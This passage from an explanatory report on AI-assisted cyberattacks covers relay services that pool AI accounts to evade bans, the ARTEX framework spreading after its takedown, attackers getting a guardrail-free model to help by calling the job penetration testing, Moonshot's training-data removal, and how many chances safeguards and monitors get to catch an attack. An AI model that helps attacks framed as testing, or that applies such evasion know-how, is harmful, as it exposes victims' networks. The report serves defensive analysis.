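Attackers can also collect accounts without stealing them. Google Threat Intelligence Group found in May 2026 that some groups used software to register premium accounts automatically and used relay services to pool accounts from several AI companies. If one account is banned, an operator using such a relay can switch to another. Google disables the accounts it finds and suggests that AI companies look for the relays' network traces. That would let a developer act against the supply of accounts instead of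 banning them one at a time.

Customers can help by capping the spending on each AI key and replacing keys regularly. Anthropic advises them to protect these keys as carefully as the passwords to their live systems. It also warns against buying discounted access from unauthorised sellers, some of whom steal their customers' credentials.

### Public frameworks and open models

ARTEX suggests that a takedown achieves little after a tool has spread. The developer removed it from the code-sharing site GitHub on 8 October 2026, about three months after releasing it. Copies, modified versions and a commercial edition remained available, according to Greig's *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’* (2026). ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026), a digest of a Hacker News article, reports that 8,427 ARTEX control panels were counted on the internet between June and late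 November, and that 7,596 of them (90%) first appeared after the takedown. Some of these panels belong to researchers and legitimate testers rather than attackers, and the count doesn't show how many panels would have appeared without the takedown.

The framework needs a model but doesn't depend on a particular one. The FBI found that attackers mostly connected it to Chinese models, especially DeepSeek's cheap Flash family, which had no observable guardrails when the operator described the job as penetration testing. Safeguards at Anthropic or OpenAI would not have affected attacks that used those models.

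Developers of open-weight models have fewer options. They can't ban a user, read a session or withdraw the files after people have downloaded them, so the best time to act is before release. The Chinese company Moonshot tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026. It removed cyber-related material from the model's training data and from the practice tasks it learned on, while keeping general programming skills, according to Baptista (2026), in *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) gives the results of Moonshot's in-house test, in which models had to exploit real software flaws:

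| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the removal | 90.5% |

The removal doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But without it, the new model would have scored 57.2 percentage points higher than its predecessor, and the removal reduced that gain by only 9.5 points, about a sixth. A model that is good at programming can apparently work out much of what else the tasks require. An attacker could also use DeepSeek's model, which scored higher. So the measure slows the spread of hacking ability a little, and would slow it more if other developers of open models copied it.

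Making a model worse at exploiting flaws also has a drawback for defenders, because it probably makes the model somewhat worse at showing them which flaws matter. Baptista reports Moonshot's own argument that open models help organisations check old software that receives little attention.

Governments could restrict the tools instead. In October, China proposed to ban exports of AI technology for generating malware and restrict exports of AI tools for finding software flaws. Such a law may discourage developers from publishing tools like ARTEX, but it can't recall the copies that people already have.

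### Early, late or where people decide

Potential victims are much better placed than AI developers to act early, before any harm. At the start of an operation, a developer has the least evidence about a user's purpose, and a strict rule affects the most honest users. A patch requires no judgement about purpose, and it stops a person, a script or an agent, even if the agent runs on a stolen API key or an open model. The NCSC's conclusion supports this kind of early action, not early refusals by AI companies.

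A developer has a better case for acting at lateral movement and exfiltration. Requests at these stages have fewer innocent explanations, and testers who need to do such work can verify themselves, so a strict rule burdens fewer people. But it can't be the only rule. Of the 832 malicious accounts that Anthropic studied, only 54 had used Claude for lateral movement, so a safeguard confined to that stage would have missed the other 778. Many of those had asked for help with malware, which somebody could use later without the model. After a failed patch, the victim can still stop the attack during lateral movement, but has perhaps three hours to do so.

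The remaining position is that safeguards should act where people must still decide, because those points are few. But this also gives defenders few chances to catch an attack. If a monitor has a 10% chance of catching the attack at each point, it has a 27% chance of catching it across three approval gates, compared with 88% across twenty technical steps. To reach 88% with three gates, it would need about a 50% chance at each one. Outsiders can also barely see the gates, and an operator can remove a gate or choose a victim privately.

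Payment is the exception, since the criminal has to deal with somebody else to get the money. It is the only human decision that police, banks and exchanges can act on without access to the model or the victim's network. This helps against extortionists and fraudsters, but spies don't ask for a ransom, and the hacktivist gave the stolen data away. If a spy service runs an open model on its own machines, neither the developer nor a bank can stop it. The victim then has to rely on its own patches and monitoring, and on any warnings from other victims.
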